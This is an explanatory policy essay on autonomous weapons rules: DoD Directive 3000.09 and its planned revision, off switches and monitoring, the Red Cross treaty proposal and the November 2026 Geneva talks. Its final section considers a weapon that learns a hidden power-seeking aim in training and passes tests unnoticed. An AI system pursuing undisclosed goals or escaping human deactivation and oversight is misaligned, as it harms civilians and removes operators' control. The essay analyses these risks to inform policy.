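The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, already requires a weapon to break off or consult an operator if it can't keep to its commander's limits of time and area. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 version, points out that the limit on area was new in 2023. But the wording on testing became softer. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

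The directive is less clear about switching weapons off. It requires designers to give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate a system's functions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways after deployment. But the directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to have an operator who can intervene during an attack. It treats weapons that have one as a special class, defined by the operator's ability to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

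A drone without a radio could meet the rule on time and area by breaking off on its own, but it is harder to see how it could satisfy the principle on deactivation once it is in the air. In practice the answer depends on three senior officials, who must approve most autonomous weapons before full development and again before the forces receive them. They must verify, among other things, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour and that its design protects it against tampering. The directive therefore requires an off switch that the enemy can't use, and the missile designers found that very hard to provide.

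The review has several exceptions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. It isn't required for supervised weapons that defend a base or a vehicle against incoming missiles and other equipment, which seem to include the Patriot. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyberweapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons.

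It is unclear how far the Pentagon follows its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts in the office that helps to teach its guidelines. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage and not all were weapons. But if nobody notices that a system is failing, nobody will know to stop it. Monitoring also costs far less than a radio that cannot be jammed.

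### The revision that has not appeared

The revision ordered in President Trump's June memorandum was due on 3 September, but there was no public sign of it by early December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the defense secretary must tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days. Some members may therefore see a new text before the public does.

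Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* suggests that the update could radically change the American approach. But Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that beneath the rhetoric there is "a lot more continuity here than change", and that the Pentagon had already announced an update.

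The memorandum supports either reading. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also says that military AI must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and can step in to correct it. If the new directive applied that definition to each weapon in flight, it would be stricter than the current one, because nobody can monitor a drone that doesn't transmit. If it applied the definition to a whole programme, engineers could meet it by studying the wreckage and changing the software before the next launch.

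In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the revision would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also warned that an enemy might cause accidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded hastily. An accident might lead an ally to withdraw access to its bases or airspace, which would benefit the enemy beyond the damage itself. An attacker therefore has a reason to misdirect a machine as well as to disable it, and an off switch provides at least some protection against misdirection.

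CSIS wants the update to define "weapon system" to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. An order to stop might then go to one program at headquarters instead of to hundreds of drones, although drones already on their way would still need to receive it. The Pentagon is organising its forces before the new rules are ready. The memorandum that Vincent obtained set 4 December as the date for sending the services guidance on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

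### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Under its basic position, which dates from May 2021, the treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and require supervision that allows someone to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Mother Jones reports that before the Geneva conference of November 2026, the organisation said states should draft binding rules within a year.

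The concern about prediction comes from how these weapons work. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains that their sensors detect features such as heat, movement or shape, which software compares with a stored target profile. Anews notes that the person who activates the weapon may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Under the laws of war, that person is expected to spare civilians and weigh the harm an attack will do, which is difficult without knowing those details.

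Among weapons in use or planned, the proposal would rule out the quadcopters that attacked soldiers near Bakhmut and the DronDoc swarm, which has a target class for people. A Harpy sent against radars in a desert might remain legal if its operators limited its flight and could call it off.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because unpredictability is a matter of degree. Gunners don't know exactly where a shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter. A trained network can recognise trucks almost perfectly in tests but fail in snow, and nobody may know this until it snows. Depending on how strictly "sufficiently" is read, the ban could cover most weapons that rely on machine learning or hardly any. The limits on time and area are much easier to check, and they contain the damage even when a weapon doesn't behave as predicted.

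### The Geneva conference

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus to act. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, but its resolutions are not binding.

At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About a hundred countries wanted binding rules soon. After overnight talks, delegates agreed on 21 November to work towards an accord by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be binding.

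The supporters argued that these weapons raise problems existing law was not written to handle, and that the technology is moving faster than the diplomacy. Some opponents answered that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon and is enough. Both sides are partly right. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it has no rule for drones like the 1996 rule that requires scattered mines to expire.

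The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings at the conference, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates sought a text everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. All of them are developing weapons that use AI, so they have an interest in the outcome apart from any legal view.

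Ukraine, China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one, so the camps did not simply divide strong armies from weak ones. What China's position would mean in practice depends largely on how the weapons are defined. A 2018 Chinese position paper listed five features of the weapons it covered, including that nobody can terminate them once they have started and that they learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. If a treaty banned only weapons with all five features, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. Even the Zaporizhzhia drone would probably be legal, since nothing suggests that it kept learning in flight.

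The American and Russian delegations had already weakened an earlier draft in Geneva. They spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine, a news agency. The agency also quotes Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who rejected an American suggestion to spend five years agreeing on a mandate and said states can conclude whole treaties in 15 months.

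Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the new mandate a "concrete result". That is fair on procedure, but any single state can still block the accord in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, though it might put pressure on others. It would probably not cover the Russian drones that prompted much of the alarm.

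### Rules about what a weapon pursues

None of these rules directly limits the aim a weapon is given, as distinct from the targets it may attack. The expert group's working characterization, adopted in September, depends on what a system can do. A treaty based on it would treat a drone that hunts radars the same as one built to make people obey, if both select and attack targets on their own.

The laws of war restrict some human purposes. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, forbids violence or threats whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and forbids orders to leave no survivors. Commanders who set a machine to frighten a town into obedience would break the first rule. But that rule concerns the commanders' purpose, so if the machine had learned that aim in training without their knowledge, a court might find that nobody had the forbidden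 purpose.

Directive 3000.09 comes somewhat closer. It requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms or intended missions change beyond what officials approved, and reviewers must examine the logic the weapon uses to select targets. They would presumably notice if someone had written "reduce the enemy's power" into a formula. But they could easily miss the same aim in a trained network, because it might behave in tests exactly like a network that had learned to attack tanks.

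The June memorandum requires military AI to be steerable, meaning that people can shape how a system works internally so that it pursues the objectives they give it. This would help against a machine that had picked up an aim by accident. But it does not restrict which objectives the government may give, so a machine would still meet the requirement if its owners wanted it to seek power over people.

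The limits on time, area and unpredictable effects may do more, although their drafters were not thinking about power-seeking machines. An order to "destroy the radars in this valley before noon" fits within these limits, but "keep these people weak" does not, because it has no end date and a capable machine could pursue it by means that nobody could list in advance. Planning software could pursue an aim like that for years without carrying a weapon. The directive covers only weapon systems, so the rules on ending an engagement may never apply to such software unless the revision adopts something like the CSIS proposal.
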